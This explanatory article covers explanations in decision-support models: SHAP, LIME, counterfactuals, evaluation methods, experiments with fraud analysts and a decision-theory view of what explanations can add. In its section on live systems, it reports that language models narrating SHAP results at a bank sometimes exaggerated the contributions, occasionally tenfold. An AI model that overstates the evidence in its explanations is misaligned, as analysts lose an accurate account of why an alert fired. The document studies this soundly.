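# Explanations in decision-support models: fitting them to the user, the decision and the time available

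## What an explanation is, and who uses it for what

A decision-support model is a computer model whose output informs a person's decision. The output may be a prediction, a warning or a recommended action, and the person can overrule it. Banks use such models to pick out suspicious card payments, hospitals to estimate patients' risks, and power grid operators to spot lines that may overload. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers often attach an explanation, which is information about why the model produced this output or about the reasons for and against it. The research field that builds and studies such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

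### One patient, two explanations

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the chance that a patient going home today will be back as an emergency within 30 days. A discharge nurse sees the estimate and decides whether to book a home visit. The average risk is 10%. For one patient the model gives 34%, and the screen shows:

- three emergency admissions in the past year: +15 points
- lives alone: +12 points
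- under 50 years old: −3 points

The sum is 10 + 15 + 12 − 3 = 34. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the model's output. For the same case, it would read: "With one emergency admission in the past year instead of three, the model would have estimated the risk at 17%." If the hospital offers visits at a risk of 20% or more, that change would have reversed the recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

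Both explanations describe the model, so they don't show that finding this patient a flatmate would cut the risk by 12 points. Living alone may be only a predictive association, a pattern that helps to forecast readmission whether or not changing it would affect the risk. The hospital needs causal evidence to know what an intervention would do.

### Where the contributions come from

The best-known methods for producing contributions are SHAP and LIME. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), starts from the average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time, recording how far each moves the estimate. The order matters. Say that the admissions come first and raise the estimate from 10% to 22%, and living alone then raises it to 37%. In the other order, living alone raises it to 19% and the admissions take it to 37%. The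 admissions add 12 points one way and 18 the other, so SHAP credits them with the average, 15. Living alone adds 15 or 9, which averages to 12. (Age takes off 3 points wherever it comes.)

The prediction is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is the average prediction and each other φ is one input's contribution. Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum "local accuracy". They proved that only one way of assigning contributions satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing input has a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

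The sum doesn't show how the factors interact. In the example, the admissions and living alone together add 27 points, 6 of which arise only when both are present, and SHAP splits those 6 evenly between the two factors. The nurse also can't get the counterfactual by subtraction. Subtracting the 15 points for three admissions from 34 gives 19, but the model's prediction for one admission was 17, because SHAP compares "three admissions" with not knowing the number.

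LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The fit chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the real model f near the case x, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that, unlike SHAP values, these weights are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the explanation is also uncertain, because the copies are a random sample.

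LIME and SHAP both add an explanation to a finished model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. The hospital could use a score sheet that gives two points for three or more admissions and one for living alone, and offer a visit to patients with at least three points. A nurse can check the score by hand, and the explanation matches the model exactly because, as Lundberg and Lee put it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models from the start when the stakes are high. The usual objection is that complex models often predict better, which has to be checked for each application.

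Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between explanations that come from the decision process and rationalisations that an outside observer of the model could have produced. They warn that the end user may be unable to tell which kind they have been given. They think a plausible rationalisation is enough when someone asks a service robot why it took an odd detour, but they want the real reason in accident investigation or legal compliance.

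### Fitting the user, the decision and the time

Several kinds of people use the same readmission model for different jobs. The time budget in the table is the time a user has between seeing the output and having to act.

| User | Decision | Time budget | Useful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Repair or retrain the model? | Days | Contributions across many cases, especially odd ones |
| Operator (the discharge nurse) | Book a visit for this patient? | About a minute | Two or three facts the nurse can check |
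| Planner (a hospital manager) | How many visiting nurses to hire next year? | Weeks | Patterns across patients, and evidence that visits prevent readmissions |
| Auditor | May the hospital go on using the model? | Weeks | Training data, error rates, how the model really works |
| Person affected (the patient) | Accept the decision or contest it? | Days | Reasons in plain words, and what would have changed the result |

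An explanation can help a developer find a flaw that a model's accuracy figure does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always under "Atheism". This kind of discovery is useful to a developer but not to a nurse in the middle of a shift.

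One person's needs also change with the task. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model while learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's score while treating that patient. The needs of different groups can also conflict. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formality that regulators and auditors look for may reduce the simplicity that end users want.

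Much of the writing on who needs which explanations is speculation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they got. Most had held more than one role. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and many preferred to change the inputs and watch what happened. The sample was small and everyone in it was mid-career or senior, but the findings are a reason to doubt that a permanent explanation panel suits everybody.

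What an explanation should show also depends on which actions are available and what errors cost. Suppose a home visit costs €100, a readmission costs €2,000, and visits prevent one in four of the readmissions that would otherwise happen. A visit then saves, on average, €500 times the patient's risk, so it pays for itself when the risk is above 20%. For a patient with an estimated risk of 34%, the visit is worthwhile whether the true risk is 31% or 37%. The decision could change if the estimate were much too high, for instance because the three "emergencies" were planned infusions that a clerk had entered under the wrong code. An explanation that shows the nurse these admissions gives her a chance to catch the error. The estimate that visits prevent one in four readmissions isn't part of any breakdown of the prediction and has to come from a trial or something like it.

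According to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), a decision needs no explanation if errors have no serious consequences, or if long study and use have already earned the system enough trust. The paper also lists time among the factors likely to shape what people need from an explanation. Someone at a bedside or running a plant must grasp it quickly, whereas a scientist may spend hours on it. The time it takes to compute an explanation also matters. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image classifier. Hardware has improved since, but a method that runs the model thousands of times per case still has to finish in the time the user has.

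### From a wish to a requirement

The requirement "the system shall explain itself" can't be tested, because any text on the screen would satisfy it. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, say that a requirement for explanations must capture who needs one, in what context, in what form and detail, and by what criteria someone will accept it. One requirement in their study, drafted with the help of a language model, was for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface were hard, when the explanations should appear or how anyone would check the result. Software developers rated it the hardest to implement of the tool-assisted requirements.

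A testable version for the discharge nurse might be as follows. When the estimated risk is 20% or more, the discharge screen shows the three largest contributions within one second, each with the date and source of the record behind it. Ward nurses using that screen decide within 60 seconds. On past cases that include known record errors, they accept fewer wrong recommendations than nurses who see only the percentage, and they reject no more of the right ones. Obaidi and colleagues would split this into several requirements with one condition each. Every number here is open to argument, and writing the numbers down lets people challenge them.

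Asking users what explanations they would like is unreliable, because people tend to say yes when offered an explanation without thinking of the drawbacks. Obaidi and colleagues call this the "why-not mentality".

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. It also treats timing as a requirement, since an explanation can come before, during or after the event, and this choice matters a good deal in air traffic control. The "provably correct" standard is hard to meet for a sampled approximation like LIME's. The definition requires a measurable gain in understanding, but not a measurable effect on a decision such as the nurse's.

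### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing explanations into three levels. The least demanding, functionally grounded evaluation, uses no human participants. The researcher instead measures a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions. This makes sense once earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks something people care about.

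In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay volunteers, do a simplified proxy task instead of making the real decision. They might choose the better of two explanations, guess the model's output from an explanation, or say which input they would change to get a different output. These experiments are good for isolating one factor, such as what people can absorb under severe time pressure.

Application-grounded evaluation is expensive because the system's intended users do their real task on real data. In the example, ward nurses would use actual patients' records to decide about home visits, some with the explanation and some without. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by a human colleague helps. Their rule for all three levels is that the test should match the claim, so anyone who claims that an explanation helps nurses has to test it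 on nurses or on a very close substitute.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but only 128 (0.7%) that they could confirm had tested an explanation on people. They searched for words in titles and abstracts, so they surely missed some, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. Many of the 128 tested students when the intended users were pilots, doctors or security experts.

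### Faithful, satisfying, useful

Explanations can be judged on faithfulness, satisfaction and behavioural value, and it is easy to test for one and then claim another. Faithfulness means that the explanation correctly reports what the model did. Satisfaction means that users like the explanation or say they trust it. Behavioural value is the measured change in decision quality from giving people the explanation. In the case of the miscoded infusions, "+15 for three emergency admissions" is faithful to a prediction that is wrong about the patient, and it improves the decision only if the nurse reads it and recognises the error.

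Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) conclude in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation raises satisfaction compared with none, whatever its quality. They had online workers solve chess puzzles with a computer's advice. Some workers read explanations with no content, such as "This move is the most advantageous", while others read ones they could learn from, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A satisfaction survey that compares a new method with no explanation is therefore very weak evidence that the method explains well.

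*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that people do not always decide better with the explanations they prefer. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given level and was right three times in four. One kind of explanation showed similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Some participants did a proxy task, guessing what the AI would say, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. Others judged the fat content themselves, and 63% of them preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, this second group answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists.

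Explanations of either kind raised overall accuracy from 68% with the AI's recommendation alone to 74%, a behavioural value of 6 percentage points. The participants were crowd workers who spent ten minutes on pictures of food, and only 65 of them saw explanations while making the real judgement. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The effects may differ in size on a hospital ward, but the warning about preferences and proxy tasks probably still applies.

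### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, as when the nurse books a visit because of the miscoded infusions. Underreliance is rejecting the model when it is right, as when she dismisses a correct warning because the patient looks well. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) extends the term "overreliance" to include giving an AI system a decision it should not make at all.

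Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. They also describe a problem with simple counts of overreliance. When a nurse agrees with wrong advice, such a count records overreliance even if she would have made the same mistake alone. Finer measures look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. They record how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

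To compute those rates, researchers need the person's answer before the advice appears, and 20 of the 22 experiments used this step-by-step procedure. But answering first can itself change how well people decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people decided best when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. An operator with a minute to act may never form that first opinion, so these experiments could overstate how appropriately people rely on advice at work. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay people or crowd workers.

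## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

Two linked experiments on card fraud used professionals instead of crowd workers. In both, the same three fraud analysts judged real past payments to a large online retailer with the help of the retailer's own fraud model. In the first experiment, seeing only a risk score made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore some of that accuracy. The second experiment matched their working conditions more closely, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. Much of the difference between the two results comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

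### The payments a model can't settle

The retailer's model, a random forest that combines the outputs of many decision trees, scores the risk of each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and declines those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag.

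For each payment the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer. The first decision usually takes about a minute.

The model's predictions are least certain for these payments, which limits how much its score, or any explanation of the score, can add to the analyst's own reading of the data. A predictive association, such as one between fraud and orders shipped far from the buyer's location, is enough reason to examine a payment more closely. The analyst doesn't need causal evidence to judge whether the payment is fraudulent.

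### An experiment in which half the payments were fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts information in stages. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and then 900 with an explanation as well. The explanations came in equal numbers from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a tool for models built from decision trees. The screen showed all three in the same format, listing in plain words the six inputs with the largest contributions, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. The analysts could approve or decline a payment but not escalate it.

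The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, and they measured decision quality mainly by accuracy. Random guessing would have scored about 50%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
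| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than guessing. With explanations, they regained between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but this gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, meaning it could plausibly have been due to chance. The researchers had chosen their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 6 to 9 points.

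The tools also gave different reasons for the same score. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their inputs, or between one and two of the six on the screen, while SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about three. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in 89.7% of them. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, and the researchers suspect that this repetition lowered its rating.

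About 15% of the payments that analysts review in their ordinary work are fraudulent, compared with half in the experiment. The analysts in the experiment declined only a fifth to a quarter of payments, which is sensible at the usual fraud rate but leads to poor accuracy when half the payments are fraudulent. If they had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate payments with fraud at 15%, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy with explanations would then have been slightly better than with the data alone, instead of worse, even though the analysts' ability to tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones had not changed.

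Even with the real share of fraud restored, accuracy isn't a good measure. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, anyone who approves every payment is right 85% of the time but catches no fraud.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, set out to repeat the experiment under realistic conditions. They replaced accuracy with a measure called Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue a retailer loses through wrong decisions as a percentage of what it would have earned by getting every decision right. Each payment counts in proportion to its amount, with a weight that depends on the outcome:

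- Approving a legitimate payment earns 4 times its amount: the sale itself, plus future purchases worth 3 times as much (λ = 3).
- Blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its amount. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale (β = 0.5) and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (δ = 0.1), and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
- Approving a fraudulent payment costs 3 times its amount (α, with the minus sign dropped). The retailer refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays processing charges. It may also attract more fraudsters and face penalties from card processors.
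- Blocking a fraudulent payment neither earns nor costs anything.

If B is the total value of wrongly blocked payments, M that of missed frauds and L that of all legitimate payments, then

PDR = [(β + δλ)B + αM] / [(1 + λ)L] = (0.8B + 3M) / 4L.

An analyst reviews ten payments of $100, eight of them legitimate, and makes two mistakes. Accuracy is 80% whichever mistakes they are. The possible revenue is 4 × $800 = $3,200. If the analyst wrongly blocks two legitimate payments, the loss is 0.8 × $200 = $160 and the regret, which is the loss as a share of possible revenue, is 5%. If the analyst lets both frauds through, the loss is 3 × $200 = $600 and the regret is 18.75%. The loss also depends on the payment amounts, so missing one $1,000 fraud costs as much as wrongly blocking 37 or 38 payments of $100.

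Escalation aside, the weights make declining a payment cheaper than approving it when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 / 3.8, or 21%. The average payment in the review band is below that threshold, so an explanation can save money only if it helps the analyst identify the payments above it.

The researchers set the weights from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts, and found that their conclusions held when they varied the values. Two of the values, the 50% and the 10%, are causal claims about how a block affects an honest customer, and past sales records alone can't establish them. A retailer could measure these effects by approving a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block and following the customers afterwards, but this would let some fraud through.

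### The same analysts under working conditions

In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept fraud at its real share of 15% and gave the analysts 500 payments they had not seen for each version of the screen. The analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that this colleague always decided correctly and added 600 seconds to the decision time for each escalated payment.

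The experiment also included two placebo arms. One highlighted inputs picked at random, and the other highlighted irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. If analysts did as well with these as with real explanations, any benefit would have to come from the mere presence of an explanation.

| What the analysts saw | Percent Dollar Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
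|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

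The score cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds, mostly by reducing escalations. Each escalation takes 600 seconds, and escalations added about 35 seconds to the average with the data alone and 13 seconds with the score. The analysts' own time per payment fell from about 44 to 38 seconds.

Accuracy rose by almost 6 points with the score, but the money lost did not change much. The analysts blocked fewer honest customers but caught about as many frauds as before, and missed frauds account for most of the regret. The LIME arm had both the highest accuracy in the table and the highest regret, although its differences from the other explanation arms may be due to chance. Every arm was less accurate than approving everything, but the analysts still reduced losses, since approving everything would give a regret of about 13% if all payments were the same size.

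Adding a real explanation to the score raised the mean time per payment by 6 to 16 seconds. The slowdown was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. None of the three explanation methods significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. The measured behavioural value was therefore about zero, while an extra 14 seconds per payment would take the retailer's staff nearly four more hours per thousand payments.

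Amarasinghe and colleagues call the contrast with the earlier experiment drastic, and they attribute a statistically significant accuracy gain from explanations to Jesus and colleagues. The earlier team's own tests found no significant gain over the score alone, so the two results are closer than that account suggests. The effect of the score is harder to explain, because the score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the earlier experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the later one. The share of fraud can't explain this reversal, because the score still lowers accuracy when the earlier figures are recalculated for 15% fraud. The analysts may have learned to use the score between the two experiments, or the 200 payments per stage in the earlier one may have been too few for a reliable result.

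### Confident, and no better

After reviewing each payment, the analysts rated their confidence. They chose the top rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of payments with the data alone and 24% with the score. Real explanations raised the share by more than another 10 percentage points. The analysts also gave higher ratings to the information they had. These three analysts' ratings favored the explanations, but their decisions give no reason to buy them.

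Practice could account for some of the rise in confidence, since the analysts saw the explanations after the other screens. But the placebo arms came last, and confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. The analysts rated the information in the placebo arms as worse than in the data-only arm, although they had the same data plus the score, so they evidently recognised that the explanations were meaningless. Yet regret was about the same as with real explanations, and the analysts didn't escalate more payments despite their doubts.

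The placebo arms also suggest that analysts spent the extra time reading the added panel, whether or not it contained anything useful. Without the penalty for escalations, they spent about 49 seconds per payment with random inputs and 53 with irrelevant ones, compared with 42 to 49 seconds with the real explanations and 38 with the score alone.

A cheaper test would probably not have given the same warning, judging by the food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues. In their proxy task, participants scored 64% with either kind of explanation. When the AI's explanation was wrong, they scored 40% with one kind and 41% with the other. Those figures would not have shown a researcher the gap that appeared when people had to judge the food themselves.

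Buçinca and colleagues think that attention is the reason. People have to study an explanation to guess the model's answer from it, but they can skip it when making a decision. In a small follow-up study, Buçinca's team asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real judgement. Eight preferred the explanations that had been the favourites in the proxy task, apparently because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention. Analysts who are asked to talk through their decisions during a bank's trial may therefore read explanations more carefully than they would in their ordinary work.

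### How much three analysts can show

Three analysts are a small sample, though they were all that were available at this retailer. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned payments to arms, and their estimates of the slowdown hardly changed when they adjusted for analyst and payment amount. The estimates may still not apply to analysts with other habits or less experience.

The order of the arms is a more serious problem. All three analysts started with the data alone, then got the score, and then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. By then they may have learned to ignore the panel. The speed rankings give this some support, since LIME was the slowest of the three tools in the 2021 experiment and the fastest in the later one. Adjusting for the analyst does not correct for order. Separating a tool's effect from the effect of practice would require mixing the arms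 from the start.

The lack of a significant improvement also doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the share caught is uncertain by roughly 11 points in either direction. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and about 39% with explanations, which is compatible with explanations doing harm or having no effect. A modest benefit is harder to rule out than the headline suggests, though the data provide no evidence of one.

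Both experiments tested only one kind of explanation, feature attributions with six inputs, so they give no evidence about counterfactual explanations, similar past cases or models simple enough to read. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, though they told the researchers that they continually learn from feedback in their normal work.

In another experiment, professional analysts reviewed 3,735 cases with explanations based on eight variants of the calculation behind SHAP. None of the variants improved their performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles covering many kinds of classification task. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly.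 Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so some of the apparent benefit may come from weaker study design.

### What the analysts asked for

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for context on the highlighted inputs, such as how those inputs had related to past decisions, so that they could build trust over time. "Shipping address differs from billing address" is of little use to an analyst if it is also true of half of all honest gift buyers. A line reporting that 40 of the last 50 reviewed payments with this combination were fraudulent would bear directly on the decision, because the analyst could compare that 80% rate with the 21% threshold.

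They also wanted the explanation to highlight the relevant parts of the record on the screen, so they could find them faster. This would help them read the record without adding more text. The experiments didn't test either idea. The analysts' preferences didn't match their performance, which is a reason to test both ideas before building them.

### Live systems in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems use language models to write the explanation in prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, where three full-time analysts look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. An early version showed SHAP contributions as a chart next to the risk score. The analysts found the chart slow to interpret, partly because they had to know how the model defined each input. The bank now has a language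 model turn the ten largest contributions into a short text. The analyst reads of a spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer history, instead of seeing a variable name with "+0.34" beside it.

The analysts reported that the texts reduced the effort of sorting alerts. In the system's first month, they confirmed 89% of its alerts as real mules, up from 61% under the bank's old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. But OCBC introduced the explanations at the same time as a far better model, so the explanations' effect can't be separated from the model's. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier hospital study, which compared five anaesthetists' performance using predictions with SHAP explanations to their performance with no model at all.

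The 89% has another weakness as evidence about explanations, because it counts the verdicts of analysts who had read the texts. A persuasive text that led an analyst to confirm an innocent customer as a mule would raise the figure. All three language models the bank compared also sometimes exaggerated the SHAP contributions in their texts, occasionally tenfold. That comparison used only confirmed mules, so it did not test what the models write about innocent customers.

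Other recent work reports only users' ratings. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six working investigators assessed AI-drafted reports of suspected money laundering. They rated the drafts 70% complete and estimated the time saved at 61%. These figures are useful to people who write such reports, but they don't show whether the investigators would have spotted a mistaken accusation in a well-written draft.

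*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 works on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three contained evidence from people using the system, and none gave a clear figure for the time or money spent per decision. The search ended in May 2026, and better evidence may exist in private because banks have good reasons not to publish details that fraudsters could exploit.

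*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) recommends an explanation method for a bank's fraud model without testing it on anyone. The model has 200 milliseconds to score a payment and explain the result. The researchers use the literature and expert judgement to grade five kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as comprehensibility and fidelity, then combine the grades with fixed weights. They recommend running SHAP on every payment, partly because it takes less than 50 milliseconds. Speed can be checked without analysts, but SHAP's 3 out of 5 for comprehensibility is an assumption about how well they would understand it, and the researchers leave studies with analysts to future work.

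OCBC could measure how much its explanatory texts help analysts by hiding the texts for a random half of the alerts and later comparing the analysts' verdicts with outcomes that don't depend on those verdicts, such as police orders to seize funds. The test would take a long time because only 11% of the 302 monthly alerts are false. That is about 33 false alarms a month, half of which would come without a text.

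## A biopsy decision: how much an explanation can add

In the second fraud experiment, the explanations had a behavioural value of about zero. The retailer can't tell from that figure whether the explanations were poor or whether even someone who made perfect use of the payment data could have done little better. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to calculate how much there is to gain before recruiting participants. In one of their examples, a doctor has a patient's chest X-ray and a model's risk estimate, and must decide whether to order a biopsy.

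### Scoring the decision

The calculation needs the possible states (the patient has the disease or doesn't), the possible actions (biopsy or no biopsy) and a utility, which is a score for each action in each state. In the example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy scores the same in both states, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that this score is 0.5 and that 40% of patients have the disease.

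| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A doctor who knows nothing about individual patients has to treat them all alike. The average score would be 0.4 if every patient had a biopsy and 0.5 if none did, so the best average score without case information is 0.5.

Now suppose the X-ray splits the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. The doctor biopsies the first group, which averages 0.7, and spares the second, which earns 0.5. The overall average is 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1. Economists call this difference the value of information. In symbols, with u(a, s) for the utility of action a in state s, and v for what the doctor sees:

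- Best score without case information: R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]
- Best score with it: R(V) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]
- Value of information: R(V) − R(∅)

In the first line the doctor picks one action for everybody, and in the second she picks the best action for each value of v before averaging. The difference can't be negative, because she could always ignore v. A perfect test would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so this X-ray provides half of what certainty would.

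Information has value here only if it changes an action. If the two groups had disease rates of 45% and 35%, the X-ray would still help predict disease, but the doctor would biopsy neither group, so the X-ray would have no value.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from the explanation

These are the scores of an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how often each combination of inputs goes with disease and always picks the best action. If this reasoner already has the X-ray and the model's prediction, a SHAP or LIME explanation adds nothing.

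An explanation method E takes the inputs x and the prediction ŷ = f(x) and produces an explanation z = E(x, ŷ). Because z is computed from x and ŷ alone, P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ). The probability of disease stays the same, so the best action and its score do too. This also holds for LIME, which samples randomly, because the random numbers are unrelated to whether the patient is ill. Decision theorists call z a "garbling" of the inputs and the prediction, meaning a processed version that can lose information about the disease but can't add any.

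The same argument applies to the prediction. An ideal reasoner who has the X-ray doesn't need the model's risk estimate either, since that is also computed from the X-ray. Few people would conclude that hospitals should drop their risk models, and the result is no better as an argument against explanations. One practical consequence is that swapping one explanation method for another doesn't raise the best achievable score, because the task and the available information determine that score. Hullman calls this counterintuitive in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*.

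Real doctors overlook things. Suppose one doctor notices the high-risk sign in only half of the patients who have it. She biopsies a quarter of all patients, 70% of whom have the disease, and scores 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55. A heat map that draws her attention to the sign could raise her score to 0.6, although everything in the map was already in the X-ray. The map could also help her judge the model. If it highlights a label in the corner of the film instead of the heart, she has a reason to distrust the model's estimate.

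She can make that judgement only because she knows something about hearts and X-rays. Guo and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't know how the inputs relate to the disease has nothing to compare the explanation with. Such a user would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### Inputs the user can't see, or has no time to read

The proof assumes that the user has the model's inputs. A discharge nurse whose screen shows only "34%" doesn't have them, so she learns something from "three emergency admissions in the past year". The proof also doesn't apply if the explanation includes information about the patient that the model never used, such as a blood test. Less obviously, a doctor may learn a good deal from seeing past patients with known diagnoses, even though an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from them because it already knows the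 disease rates.

Guo and colleagues mention limited time as one reason people fail to choose the best action. It seems fair to infer that having too little time can have the same effect as hidden inputs, because users can't use a field they have no time to read. Let xₜ be the part of the record that a user can read in t seconds. The explanation draws on the whole record, so it isn't a garbling of xₜ and can add information even for an ideal reasoner who has only xₜ.

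Suppose the telltale sign is equally likely to be in any of five places in the record, and the doctor has time to check one. She finds it in a fifth of the high-risk patients, so she biopsies 10% of all patients and scores 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52. An explanation that identifies the right place could raise her score to 0.6. A colleague with time to check all five places scores 0.6 without it. The same explanation therefore adds up to 0.08 to the first doctor's score and nothing to her colleague's.

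Reading the explanation also takes time. If the doctor would otherwise have spent that time checking an area herself, the explanation helps only when she learns more from it than she would have from checking.

### Three values to compare

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, two of which need no user study of the explanation.

The theoretical value is how much an ideal reasoner gains from having the case information rather than none. In the example, it is 0.1. The calculation includes the inputs as well as the explanation, because an explanation may help people use information that was already in the inputs. If the theoretical value is tiny, the task is poorly suited to testing any explanation.

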